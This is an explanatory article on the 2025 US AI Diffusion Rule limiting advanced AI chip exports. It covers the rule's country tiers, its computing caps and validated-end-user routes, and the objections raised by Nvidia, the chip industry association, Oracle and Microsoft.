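# How Allies, Gulf States and Technology Companies Reacted to the 2025 US Limits on AI Chip Exports

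## What the January 2025 rule on AI chip exports did

The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, better known as the Diffusion Rule, was a US export regulation that limited how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy. The Biden administration announced it on 13 January 2025, a week before Donald Trump returned to office. It came from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls. The rule let a small group of allies keep buying almost freely, blocked nearly all sales to adversaries, and set numerical caps for the very large group of countries in between. Poland, Israel, India, the Gulf states, the data-centre hubs of Southeast Asia and much of the American technology industry objected. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would drop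 the rule. It formally removed the rule in November 2026.

### Why the United States controls AI chips

Most of the chips at issue are GPUs (graphics processing units), which do the bulk of the arithmetic in training and running AI models. Training a leading model takes thousands of them, working together for months. It produces a file of numbers, the model's weights, which anyone who obtains it can copy and send anywhere. Designs and code spread almost as easily. GPUs are harder to move, since someone has to buy them, ship them and house them in a building with a large power supply. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the text of the rule itself, relies on this difference to argue that whoever cannot assemble a large cluster of chips cannot train a leading model, whatever else they have copied.

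BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) records that the first controls came on 7 October 2022. BIS began to require a licence for advanced chips bound for China, reasoning that the Chinese military and intelligence services would use them to plan operations, model weapons and run mass surveillance. A year later it extended the requirement to other countries it considered risky, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. It also began to require licences for companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country, wherever their data centres were.

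Earlier controls did not restrict chip sales to most of the world, so a company in Warsaw, Bangalore or Kuala Lumpur could buy Nvidia's best chips without a licence. Under the Diffusion Rule, BIS required a licence for every destination unless an exception applied.

### Three groups of countries

Commentators soon numbered the groups. Tier 1 consisted of the United States and 18 favoured partners. Twelve were in Europe: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Sweden, Norway, Denmark and Finland. The other six were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. Companies based and operating in Tier 1 could buy chips without a licence once they had signed a certificate promising not to pass them to companies from outside the group, and not to rent them to such companies for training the most advanced models.

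BIS gave two tests for membership in Tier 1. The government had to have measures against diversion, meaning the resale, smuggling or other transfer of chips to buyers or countries that the rules exclude. The country also needed an "ecosystem" in which firms would use advanced AI to further security interests it shared with the United States. BIS listed the countries without explaining how any of them had done on either test, so a government left off the list could not tell from the rule which test it had failed. The list also differed from Country Group A:5, BIS's existing list of close partners that face the fewest licence requirements under US export rules. The tables in BIS's *Part 740* include Austria, the Czech Republic, Greece and Hungary in A:5, but the rule left all four out of Tier 1.

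Tier 3 covered destinations under a US arms embargo. *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a summary by the law firm Perkins Coie, lists Macau and 22 countries, including China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cambodia, Iraq, Lebanon and Nicaragua. Little changed for them because BIS kept its presumption that it would refuse a licence.

All other countries, including Singapore and Yemen, fell into Tier 2. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* put the number of capped countries at about 120, which looks low, since subtracting the other two groups from the 193 members of the United Nations leaves roughly 150. Many of these had no plans for a large AI data centre and would never have come near a cap. In *The AI Diffusion Framework*, the think tank CSIS named Malaysia, India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and Singapore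 among the economies with most to lose.

The rule applied a company's home-country tier to its operations abroad. If a firm from a Tier 2 country built a data centre in Germany, it could not use the Tier 1 exception and had to apply for a licence.

### What a Tier 2 country could still buy

BIS stated nearly all its limits in total processing performance (TPP), a measure of computing power. A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it is working on. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing Washington's new AI accelerator export rules* lists Nvidia's H200, a leading data-centre GPU when the rule came out, at 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. The worldwide licence requirement began at a TPP of 4,800, or lower for some densely built chips, so the H200 was far above the threshold.

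The basic limit for a Tier 2 country was 790,000,000 TPP. An H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so the limit covered about 49,900 of them, which is where the "50,000 GPUs" in most press reports came from. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of 20,800, so the same limit would have covered only about 38,000 of those. As chips got faster, a country would have reached its limit with fewer of them.

| What the limit applied to | Limit in TPP | Equivalent in Nvidia H200s |
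|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26,900,000 | about 1,700 |
| Country cap, 2025 to 2027 | 790,000,000 | about 49,900 |
| Country cap, doubled by government agreement | 1,580,000,000 | about 99,800 |
| National validated end user, per country, first quarter of 2025 | 633,000,000 | about 40,000 |
| National validated end user, per country, last quarter of 2025 | 1,582,500,000 | about 100,000 |
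| National validated end user, per country, 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | about 320,000 |

Universities, hospitals and ordinary companies could each receive small orders, up to about 1,700 GPUs a year, without a licence. These did not count towards the national limit, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*. Under BIS's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025), the allowance belonged to the parent company, so a group could not get more by setting up subsidiaries. The seller also had to send BIS a signed statement from the buyer, and sales through distributors did not qualify.

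Larger orders needed a licence and counted toward the country's cap. BIS would presume approval until a country reached its cap and refuse applications after that. A single cap covered 2025 to 2027, though chips sent before 2025 did not count and a country could replace those that broke or left the country. The cap was the same for every country, so India, with more than 1.4 billion people, got the same allowance as Malta.

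A government could raise its country's cap by up to 100% by assuring Washington that it would protect the chips. BIS left a space in the regulation for the names of countries that had given these assurances, but had listed none when the rule was published.

Companies could get far more computing power through a third route, by becoming validated end users, which BIS approved in advance to receive controlled chips. The Diffusion Rule created two kinds of validated end user for data centres. Companies from almost anywhere outside Tier 3 could apply to become national validated end users, with a separate approval for each country in which they wanted to build. Each approval came with its own allowance, which rose every quarter until 2027, and several approved companies could operate in the same country. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) confirms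 that none of their chips counted against the country cap. By 2027 one such company could have held more than six times as much computing power as the basic cap allowed for a whole country.

Universal validated end users had to come from the United States or another Tier 1 country, and needed only one approval for the whole world outside Tier 3. They could place at most 25% of their AI computing power outside Tier 1, and at most 7% in any one country there. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. An American company with the equivalent of a million H200s could therefore have put 70,000 in Malaysia, and 250,000 across all Tier 2 countries, without any of them counting towards a country's cap. Hyperscalers, companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google that run very large cloud data centres worldwide, had the most to gain.

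The 50,000 figure overstates how tight the rule was, because it limited only buyers without special status. A country could in principle host several times that number. But special status was harder to get for companies from Tier 2. BIS promised to decide complete applications for universal status within 30 days but set no deadline for national ones. National applicants had to list their current and potential customers and show that they could prove their chips had not left the country, for instance by timing signals to nearby secure servers. The rule also required an arrangement between their own government and Washington. It is unclear how generously BIS would have granted national status, because the US government abandoned the rule before companies had to comply with it.

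### The government's reasons

BIS's first concern was that chips would be diverted to China. It cited public reporting that Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in countries without controls to buy chips they could not get at home. BIS believed that even a shipment to a vetted company in an allied country carried some risk, and that a worldwide licence requirement would at least let the government see where the chips were going.

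Its second concern was where the most advanced AI would be located. BIS expected the next generation of models to make it much easier for people without expert training to build chemical or biological weapons or mount cyberattacks. It wanted the clusters that could train such models to be in low-risk countries, and it wanted time to study each generation before the means to produce it spread. It therefore set the allowances for national validated end users about 12 months behind the cluster size it thought the most advanced models would need. The country cap was meant to allow for any model less advanced than those at the frontier. For the same reason, BIS introduced a control on the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Licence applications to send these weights to companies from outside Tier 1 would face a presumption of denial, but BIS did not control openly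 published weights.

These two concerns call for different limits. Diversion depends on where chips end up, and a government can do a good deal to prevent it with inspections, delivery records and competent customs officers. A cap only limits how much can leak. If the concern is frontier training in the wrong place, the number of chips is what matters, and a cap is useful even when every chip stays where the seller delivered it. Much of the rule's arithmetic makes sense only for this second concern. A country that could show it had never let a chip reach China had addressed only the diversion concern, which was perhaps the smaller part of the case for capping it.

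BIS also meant the caps to push companies to apply for validated status, because that status came with security standards. Approved data centres had to meet FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest general security standard for cloud services holding unclassified data, and have an outside assessor confirm it every year. Their server areas could have no windows, and they needed either guards on patrol around the clock or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. They also had to vet staff, count their chips for BIS twice a year and end any dependence on advanced chips and networking equipment from Chinese companies. American hyperscalers that wanted universal status faced the same requirements.

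BIS still wanted Tier 2 countries to be able to use AI. It argued that the economic and social benefits would fall short unless trusted companies abroad could get large quantities of chips, and it placed no new restriction on using American models over the internet. Customers in Tier 2 countries could also keep running models through remote access, which means using chips over a network without any chip crossing a border. But they needed BIS's permission to rent a validated company's chips to train a model above the 10^26 threshold.

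### From announcement to removal

BIS issued the Diffusion Rule as an interim final rule, a regulation that an agency issues before taking public comments. The rule formally took effect on 13 January 2025 and appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, two days later. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, which was also the last day for comments. They had until 15 January 2026 to meet the security standards on buildings, networks and staff.

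On 13 May 2025 BIS announced that it would rescind and replace the rule, and that its enforcement staff would not apply it in the meantime, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, later found that BIS had only begun the process of rescinding the rule, which was still in the Code of Federal Regulations. The rule remained legally in force but unenforced for a year and a half after the announcement. A new interim final rule formally repealed it, according to Gayed's *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026), and took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

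## Nvidia and the chip industry's fight over foreign sales

Nvidia, the California company that designs most of the world's AI chips, attacked the Diffusion Rule on the day BIS announced it. *Nvidia exec says the AI chipmaker 'looks forward' to Trump's return* (Dangor, 2025) reports that Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle had lobbied unsuccessfully against the rule. Nvidia held over 80% of the GPU market, according to *Nvidia lashes out at Biden's last-minute export controls on AI chips* (Goldman, 2025), so limiting AI chip exports in practice mostly meant limiting Nvidia's exports.

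### What Nvidia stood to lose

In its annual report for the year to 26 January 2025, Nvidia (2025) reported that 53% of its revenue came from outside the United States. That figure is a poor guide to what the caps could have cost the company, because it counts sales by billing address. Singapore was Nvidia's largest foreign market on that basis because customers centralised their invoicing there, but shipments to Singapore made up less than 2% of revenue. Later in 2025 the company began counting sales by the location of the customer's headquarters, and Nvidia's *Segment Information* (2026) gives sales for the year to January 2025 on the new basis.

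| Nvidia's revenue, year to 26 January 2025 | By billing address | By customer's headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $61.3 billion (47%) | $77.5 billion (59%) |
| Taiwan | $20.6 billion (16%) | $23.6 billion (18%) |
| China, including Hong Kong | $17.1 billion (13%) | $25.0 billion (19%) |
| Singapore | $23.7 billion (18%) | counted under "everywhere else" |
| Everywhere else | $7.9 billion (6%) | $4.4 billion (3%) |

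The rule left American and Taiwanese companies in Tier 1, and China was already under stricter controls. Companies from all other countries, including France and Japan as well as India and the United Arab Emirates, brought in about 3% of revenue. Tier 2 probably mattered more to Nvidia than that figure suggests, because many buyers get their chips through server manufacturers, which may be Taiwanese or American, and American cloud companies put some of their chips in Tier 2 countries. Neither column shows how much of Nvidia's revenue came from chips that ended up under a cap, but the share was almost certainly far less than 53%.

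Alvin Nguyen of the research firm Forrester called a financial loss for the chip companies "guaranteed" in TechTarget's *Biden's AI diffusion rule met with heavy backlash*. But Nvidia could probably have sold most of the capped chips to other customers, because demand in the United States was growing so fast. In the following year, with the caps never enforced, Nvidia's revenue rose by 65% to $215.9 billion. Sales to American customers grew by $72 billion, while sales to companies based outside the United States, Taiwan and China fell slightly to $4.3 billion.

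The annual report lists more concerns, some of them more persuasive than the loss of immediate sales. Nvidia expected universal validated end users to gain an advantage abroad, and said they might prefer their own accelerators to its GPUs. The rule could therefore have steered foreign demand towards hyperscalers that were designing rival chips. Nvidia also feared retaliation by foreign governments, and warned that it might have to move some operations out of the affected countries. It did not name the countries, but it had $840 million of property and equipment in Israel, which was in Tier 2.

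### Ned Finkle's statement

Ned Finkle, Nvidia's vice president of government affairs, objected in a company statement on 13 January that BIS was restricting mainstream computing, including technology that people already had in gaming PCs. Nvidia's annual report, signed six weeks later, gives this claim little support. It names eleven products that would need a licence worldwide, including the H100, H200 and B200. Nearly all are data-centre chips, one is a workstation card, and none belongs to GeForce, Nvidia's gaming line. The list was not exhaustive, and BIS had restricted a gaming card, the RTX 4090, for China and some other countries in 2023. Nvidia had reason to worry that faster gaming cards would one day cross the threshold, but Finkle was describing the rule as it stood.

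A person at Nvidia told The National that the limits would make it harder for countries such as the United Arab Emirates to build computing capacity for health care, scientific research and other work unrelated to frontier AI. This is true, because BIS counted chips regardless of their use. The exception for small orders, about 1,700 GPUs a year, would have been ample for a single hospital or university, but a national cloud company serving hundreds of them would have needed validated status or a share of the country's cap.

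Finkle also wrote that the rule "would do nothing to enhance U.S. security". He gave no reason, and "nothing" is hard to defend. Goldman recalled a *Wall Street Journal* report from July 2024 about an underground network that was moving Nvidia chips into China, partly through sellers in Singapore. The licence requirement would have given BIS some view of such sales. Nvidia was more careful in its annual report, where it complained that licensing for the countries under control since 2023 had been slow, and that BIS had attached onerous conditions even to systems too small to train a frontier model. The argument that licensing imposes a heavy burden for a small gain in security is much stronger than the one Finkle made in public.

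He also argued that the rule would weaken American competitiveness and squander the country's technological lead. That claim depends on whether foreign buyers could get chips from other suppliers.

The statement was also an open appeal to the incoming president. Finkle credited the first Trump administration with laying the foundation of American success in AI, and looked forward to "a return to policies that strengthen American leadership". He did not mention that the same administration had started some of the technology controls on China that Biden's officials later expanded. Goldman described the appeal as a marked departure for Nvidia, which had usually let trade associations speak for it. The month before, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had declined to criticise another set of Biden controls and called his dealings with the administration "great".

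### The trade association and the Commerce Department

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members account for 99% of the American chip industry by revenue, also opposed the rule, but in more measured terms. The association and SEMI, which represents the makers of chipmaking tools, had written to President Biden before the announcement, according to Virtualization Review's *Nvidia Blasts Biden AI Move, Lauds Trump Actions* (2025). On 13 January the association's president, John Neuffer, warned in its *SIA Statement on Biden Administration Action Imposing New Export Controls* (2025) that the United States was "ceding strategic markets to our competitors", and complained about the haste and lack of consultation. He did not praise Trump, and he offered to help find an approach that protected national security. In its formal comment of 15 April the association called the rule flawed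 and asked BIS to "rethink" it, as reported in Export Compliance Daily's *Chip Industry Group Urges BIS to Revisit 'Burdensome' AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). By then its main complaint was that the controls' complexity and reach would do long-term damage to American chip companies.

Alan Estevez, the Commerce under secretary who ran BIS, publicly defended the rule the day after Nvidia's statement. He repeated BIS's warnings about military use, cyberattacks and biological weapons, but said China would eventually develop AI models capable of these things whatever Washington did. He called export controls "a hurdle, a bump in the path", according to CSIS's transcript, *Reflecting on the Commerce Department's Role in Protecting Critical Technology*.

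The moderator also asked Estevez whether the controls would speed up China's effort to do without American technology. He replied that China had begun that effort before the controls and that the controls were making it harder. His answer was reasonable but did not address the industry's main worry, which was what Malaysia or India would buy.

Estevez unintentionally gave the industry another argument, that BIS was poorly equipped to handle the worldwide licence requirement for AI chips it was about to introduce. He said its budget had been essentially flat since 2010, apart from money for a new office, while its licensing work had at least doubled. Staff still had to do some searches of its licensing records by hand.

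### Would capped countries have bought Chinese chips?

Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025), published ten days after the announcement, gave the fullest independent version of the industry's argument. It predicted that countries in the middle tier would refuse to become "computing backwaters" and would invest in supply chains outside American jurisdiction and form closer technology ties with China. It also predicted that new chipmakers would take the sales that American companies had to turn away. It named Brazil, India, Israel and the United Arab Emirates as able to make such investments. Oracle and Microsoft made similar arguments.

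For this to happen soon, China needed chips to sell, and the obvious supplier was Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company that designs the Ascend AI chips. On 12 June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who had taken over Estevez's job under Trump, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year. That was less than Huawei needed, and Kessler expected "most or all" of them to go to companies in China, according to *Huawei to produce no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025* (2025). Kessler ran the agency responsible for the controls, so he had some interest in showing that they worked. But his administration had just announced it was dropping the Diffusion Rule, and a low figure for Huawei weakened one of the main arguments for doing so.

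CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* puts the basic country cap at roughly 50,000 GPUs equivalent to Nvidia's H100. Even if an Ascend chip had been as good as an H100, Huawei's entire output for 2025 would have matched the caps of four of the roughly 150 Tier 2 countries. If "most" of the chips stayed in China, fewer than 100,000 were left for export, which is less than the caps of two countries. If Huawei had exported one chip in ten, the total would have been 20,000, about as many as a dozen foreign buyers together could have imported from the United States in a year without a licence.

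Nobody knows how much demand there would have been above the caps, because no country ever reached one. Most of the 150 Tier 2 countries would have stayed well below, but a large Huawei project in one or two of them would have been enough to embarrass Washington. On 19 May 2025 Malaysia announced what a minister called the first deployment of Huawei's Ascend chips outside China, then played it down within days, according to Fortune (2025). That episode does not fit the industry's argument well. The announcement came six days after BIS had said it would drop the caps, and if this really was the first such deployment, Huawei had hardly begun to export the chips.

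Under the rule, validated end users could not depend on advanced Chinese chips. A company that filled a gap with Huawei's Ascend chips would therefore also have risked losing access to the larger American supply.

China's shortage of AI chips continued into 2026. In January Estevez, who had by then left government, still described computing power as one of China's key constraints, in Covington's *China Stands to Close Gap in Tech Race With Relaxed US Controls* (2026). In February Nvidia left all data-centre computing sales to China out of its revenue forecast. If American chips were not reaching Chinese companies, Huawei had even more unmet demand at home, and every chip it exported left one fewer for Chinese AI companies. Beijing might have accepted that to gain influence, but only on a small scale.

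The claim that China would fill the gap does not hold up for 2025 and 2026, but it is more plausible over a longer period. Kessler himself warned against "a false sense of security" because China was catching up quickly, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). Governments and cloud companies plan data centres years ahead, so a buyer who expects a shortage of American chips has a reason to pay for alternatives even before they are good. Nvidia wrote in its annual report that shifting controls had already led some foreign governments to ask its customers to buy from competitors. BIS had set the country cap only up to 2027 and could have raised it as Chinese production grew, but it was searching its records by hand and might not have noticed that growth in time.

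### DeepSeek

A week after BIS announced the rule, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that competed with leading American chatbots and had reportedly cost far less to build. Nvidia's shares fell 16% in the last week of January because investors feared that AI companies would need fewer of its chips.

Supporters of tighter controls treated DeepSeek's R1 model as evidence that chips were getting past the existing ones. Howard Lutnick, Trump's nominee for commerce secretary, suggested at his confirmation hearing that DeepSeek had evaded the controls, and promised a "very strong" response. Officials began to investigate whether the company had bought banned Nvidia chips through intermediaries in Singapore, according to Lai, Hawkins and Wingrove (2025), in *Nvidia CEO Huang meets Trump at White House on Friday*. OPB's *Trump administration backs off Nvidia's H20 chip crackdown*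 (2025) reports that in February Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, cited DeepSeek in a joint call for controls on the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia was still allowed to sell in China.

The opposing argument was that China had nearly caught up despite the controls, so the United States should sell to everyone else while it still led. Huang came close to making this argument on 30 April, when he told reporters that the world had "changed fundamentally" since the rule's release and that China was "right behind us". King and Hordern (2025), in *Nvidia CEO urges Trump to change rules for AI chip exports*, reported that he singled out Huawei. They did not report him naming DeepSeek, whose R1 model was the most famous Chinese advance of those months.

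DeepSeek's R1 weakened BIS's premise that good models need large clusters. If a good model needs fewer chips, a cap of 50,000 chips does less to stop a country from building one. But if DeepSeek had used smuggled chips, the case for tracking sales in third countries would have been stronger, though not the case for capping sales to countries with no record of chip smuggling.

### Nvidia's lobbying up to May 2025

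Nvidia spent very little on federal lobbying before the AI boom, only $90,000 in 2022 and $500,000 in 2023, by Goldman's account. It spent $640,000 in 2024 and $4.95 million in 2025, according to *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*, an analysis by Issue One, which campaigns against the tech industry's influence.

Nvidia spent $940,000 on lobbying in the first quarter of 2025, according to Quiver Quantitative (2025), and $620,000 in the second, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). About $3.4 million of the year's total therefore came after June, when the administration had already promised to drop the Diffusion Rule, so the jump does not show how much Nvidia spent to defeat it. Still, the first quarter alone exceeded the whole of 2024, and Nvidia did lobby on the rule. Its *Lobbying Report* (2025) for that quarter lists "Interim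 Final Rule (IFR) 00636" among the subjects, which matches BIS's number for the Diffusion Rule in the Federal Register. Finkle signed the report. He and a colleague who had worked in the first Trump White House lobbied both houses of Congress, the Commerce and Treasury departments and the National Security Council, among others. The first-quarter spending also covered energy, competition policy and workforce issues.

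Huang met Trump for the first time on 31 January, at the White House. A person familiar with the meeting told Lai and colleagues that it had been planned for weeks and was not a response to DeepSeek. Lutnick also attended, according to *What happened during the meeting between Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Donald Trump?* (Combs, 2025). Nvidia said only that the two men had discussed semiconductors and AI policy. A person at the company told Combs it was no surprise that the rule was still in place, because Trump did not yet have a commerce secretary. Trump called the meeting good and repeated that he would put tariffs on chips.

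For some time there was little sign that the industry's objections were working. In late February The National (2025) reported that analysts at CSIS expected Trump to keep the rule and possibly expand it. Nvidia's influence looked uncertain in April, when the government considered new restrictions on its H20 chip. OPB reported on 9 April that the White House had backed away from them after Nvidia promised to invest in American data centres. Yet Nvidia (2025) later disclosed that the government had informed it that same day that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China. The company took a $4.5 billion charge on unsold chips and purchase commitments.

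Huang was still asking for changes on 30 April, two weeks before BIS announced that it would rescind the rule. He told reporters that the United States should "accelerate the diffusion of American AI technology around the world", and that he did not know what a new rule would contain. On 21 May Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, complained that the Biden rule had divided the world into "GPU haves and GPU have-nots". He said that the administration agreed with Huang about most trading partners but not about China. Transport Topics' *Trump Team Resists Nvidia, Upholds AI Export Curbs to China* reported that Krishnan still saw broad concern in both parties about what would happen to the chips once they arrived there.

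## Why Oracle, Microsoft and Anthropic took different positions

Nvidia makes its money selling chips, so it had little reason to support any limit on foreign sales. The American companies that bought its chips had more mixed interests. Cloud companies put chips in data centres around the world and rent out the computing power. The Diffusion Rule gave the largest of them a way around its country caps that foreign rivals would have struggled to use. AI developers mostly want chips for their own models. Oracle asked the government to withdraw the rule. Microsoft wanted to keep the rule's security standards but drop its caps. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, supported the rule and wanted parts of it tightened.

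### Oracle's case against the rule

Ken Glueck, an executive vice president at Oracle, published three posts about the rule, two of them before BIS released it. He wrote the first, *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons* (Glueck, 2024), on 19 December, working from a draft of the rule that was more than 200 pages long. He called the plan the government's worst technology idea ever, worse than the Clipper Chip, the Clinton administration's failed attempt to control encryption. He disliked the country quotas most, because they were based on the assumption that buyers had no other suppliers. GPUs work in large groups, so a buyer limited to weaker chips could use more of them. Glueck called this "Mario's Law", a joking reference to the chips' history in video games.

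Buyers can make up for weaker chips by using more of them, but the extra chips and electricity are expensive. Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) lists Huawei's Ascend 910C at 780 trillion operations per second and Nvidia's GB200 at 2,500. By those figures, a buyer would need about three of the Huawei chips, and twice the electricity, to match one GB200. Huawei also had very few chips to export in 2025.

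Glueck's second post, *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* (Glueck, 2025), dated 5 January, focused on cloud companies. He objected to the worldwide licence requirement, noting that neither of the two government threat assessments cited in the draft listed Portugal, for example, as a country of concern. He also argued that most GPUs in commercial clouds do routine work such as detecting bank fraud, and that BIS was about to regulate nearly all commercial cloud computing in the world.

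He called the exemption for small orders "essentially a null set" because, in the draft as he described it, all small orders to a country shared one limit. That objection applied much less to the final rule, which let each buyer import about 1,700 GPUs a year outside the country's cap. But the exemption was still of little use to a cloud company serving thousands of customers from one data centre.

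Glueck's most practical complaint was about FedRAMP High, the security standard for validated end users. He warned that most commercial data centres, even in the United States, did not meet it and had no reason to, since they did not hold government data. He thought upgrading them would change the economics of building data centres abroad, but he did not estimate the cost.

In his third post, *America Last* (Glueck, 2025), dated 4 February, he wrote that no data centre in the world met the standard. One of its requirements, SA-9(5), is that a data centre must be in US territory or under US jurisdiction. BIS can hardly have meant to enforce that on foreign sites, since it had created the status partly to approve them. But the requirement suggests that BIS adopted the standard without much thought about how it would work abroad.

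### The claim that the market would shrink by 80%

Glueck claimed in January that the rule shrank the global chip market open to American companies by 80%, to China's benefit. He showed no calculation, and his only footnote for the claim links to a *Wall Street Journal* article whose URL suggests it is about chip manufacturing and Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, rather than an estimate of the market.

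Buyers outside the United States, Taiwan and China accounted for about 3% of Nvidia's revenue by headquarters and about 24% by billing address, both far below 80%. In *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) used data on individual data centres collected by their research firm, SemiAnalysis, and found that most existing and planned AI capacity was in Tier 1, mainly in the United States. They thought the rule might not reduce total chip shipments much, because companies would build in Tier 1 instead or leave foreign projects to American hyperscalers. Brookings, however, expected global demand for American-designed chips to fall, so Glueck may have been right about the direction.

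The closest figure to 80% in Glueck's own posts comes from a count of countries. In February he put 18 countries in Tier 1, 143 in Tier 2 and 23 in Tier 3, so Tier 2 made up 78% of the total. If the 80% figure came from a similar count, it gave Yemen the same weight as Germany. Glueck did not repeat the 80% figure in February.

### The narrower rule Oracle proposed

Glueck accepted that the United States should control some uses of GPUs abroad. In January he named two, designing weapons of mass destruction and developing frontier models that might lead to artificial general intelligence. He suggested that BIS write a rule for these and other high-risk uses, and restrict who could have very large numbers of GPUs. He said BIS should first find out where the largest clusters were, who controlled them and who their customers were. Clusters big enough to train a frontier model would be easy to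 find, he said, because they use so much electricity.

This proposal fits the government's concern about where companies train frontier models, and it would have left hospitals and banks alone. It would have done much less about diversion. Glueck argued that chips in an American cloud could not disappear unnoticed, because the cloud company owns them, monitors them and earns money from them. He was probably right, but smugglers can buy through resellers and shell companies, and BIS would not have seen those sales under a rule confined to huge clusters. Patel and colleagues also noted that Chinese companies such as ByteDance had been using GPUs outside China through cloud companies, which requires no smuggling.

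By February, Glueck wanted the government to withdraw the rule and start again with a public proposal. He thought the proposal could wait 90 days.

### How the rule divided cloud companies

Oracle had its own reason to want the government to start over on the rule. To use universal validated status, an American company had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States, with at most 25% in Tier 2 countries and 7% in any one of them. Because these limits were percentages, a company with a million GPUs could have put ten times as many in Malaysia as one with 100,000.

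A smaller company that had already built abroad faced a harder problem. A company with 100,000 GPUs, 20,000 of them in a single Tier 2 country, would have had to move 13,000 out of that country to get down to 7%, or expand to about 286,000 GPUs in total without adding any there.

Patel and colleagues expected the major American hyperscalers to keep well over half of their computing power at home for the next few years and to stay safely within the 25% limit. They found that Microsoft's planned investments in Malaysia would bring it up to the limit there. They found that Oracle was "way over the limitations" and wrote that it stood to lose the most. Glueck did not mention this in his posts, where he listed Oracle with Google, Amazon and Microsoft as companies that could apply for universal status.

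He did attack the percentages. He divided 25 by 7 to get 3.57 and concluded that the limits could shrink 143 Tier 2 countries to "three and a half". This is true only if a company builds up to the maximum in every country it enters. A company could instead have put 1% in each of 25 countries, and its competitors could have chosen 25 others.

Glueck's better point was that a company could earn a larger allowance abroad by adding GPUs at home, even if it used them only for gaming. More GPUs in Texas would have permitted more in Malaysia, even though the risk of smuggling in Malaysia had not changed. Tying the foreign allowance to domestic GPUs does nothing to prevent diversion, though it fits BIS's other aim of keeping the largest clusters in low-risk countries.

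Rivals from Tier 2 countries could not get universal status, so a cloud company from India would have had to seek national approval country by country. Patel and colleagues counted 19 certification and policy requirements for validated status, and applications had to go through the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments. A company with a million GPUs can spread the cost of lawyers and auditors over far more chips than one with 10,000.

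Size alone did not determine how much the rule hurt a company. Patel and colleagues expected the largest specialist AI cloud companies, including CoreWeave in the United States, Nebius in the Netherlands and G42 in Abu Dhabi, to carry on much as before. They could expand in Tier 1 countries and get licences for Tier 2. The rule was worse for developers building data centres in Tier 2 countries to rent to others, and for local cloud companies without validated status. Oracle was far larger than most of these, but it too had planned to build in places the rule restricted. It could have applied for national status in a country where it was over the limit, but BIS had no deadline to answer.

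### Microsoft's middle position

Microsoft had lobbied against the rule before BIS announced it. In January, though, Microsoft was "confident" that it could "comply fully", according to EMEA Tribune's *Google calls for weakened copyright and export rules in AI policy proposal*. GZERO Media noted that Nvidia had objected immediately, while Microsoft waited until late February to criticise the rule.

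On 27 February Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, set out the company's objections in *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*. He asked the administration to drop the caps and stop putting friendly countries in Tier 2, naming Switzerland, Poland, Greece, Singapore, India, Indonesia, Israel, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. He wanted it to keep the requirement that advanced chips go to secure, certified data centres, along with the restrictions on how customers could use them. He also wanted the Commerce Department to have enough resources to enforce these rules and approve applications faster.

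Smith argued mainly that the caps would weaken customers' confidence. A business choosing a cloud provider wants to know that it will be able to buy more computing power in later years, so a cap can deter it long before its country reaches the limit. This argument is more persuasive than predicting an immediate shortage, but harder to test. Smith reported that customers were worried, but did not name any that had gone elsewhere. Microsoft could also have reassured many of them once it had universal status, because its chips would not have counted towards any country's cap, though it would still have faced its own percentage limits.

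Smith wrote that Microsoft would spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure that year, more than half of it in the United States. This figure does not show how close the company was to those limits, because it measures spending rather than computing power and does not separate data centres in Germany from those in Malaysia. Smith also had an argument for Trump's trade advisers. Microsoft's expansion in Poland would use electrical generators built by workers in Indiana, so a limit on Polish data centres could also reduce American manufacturers' sales.

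Smith repeated the request to the Senate Commerce Committee on 8 May, five days before BIS announced that it would drop the rule. In his written testimony, *Winning the AI race* (Smith, 2025), he said Microsoft was building AI infrastructure in more than forty countries. He compared the contest over AI with the one over telecoms equipment, in which Huawei's subsidised products had displaced Western ones across much of the developing world. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because Huawei had plenty of telecoms equipment to sell but few AI chips. When Senator Andy Kim asked how the government could help spread American technology, Smith again supported controls against diversion to China and opposed the caps, according to Tiber Creek Group (2025).

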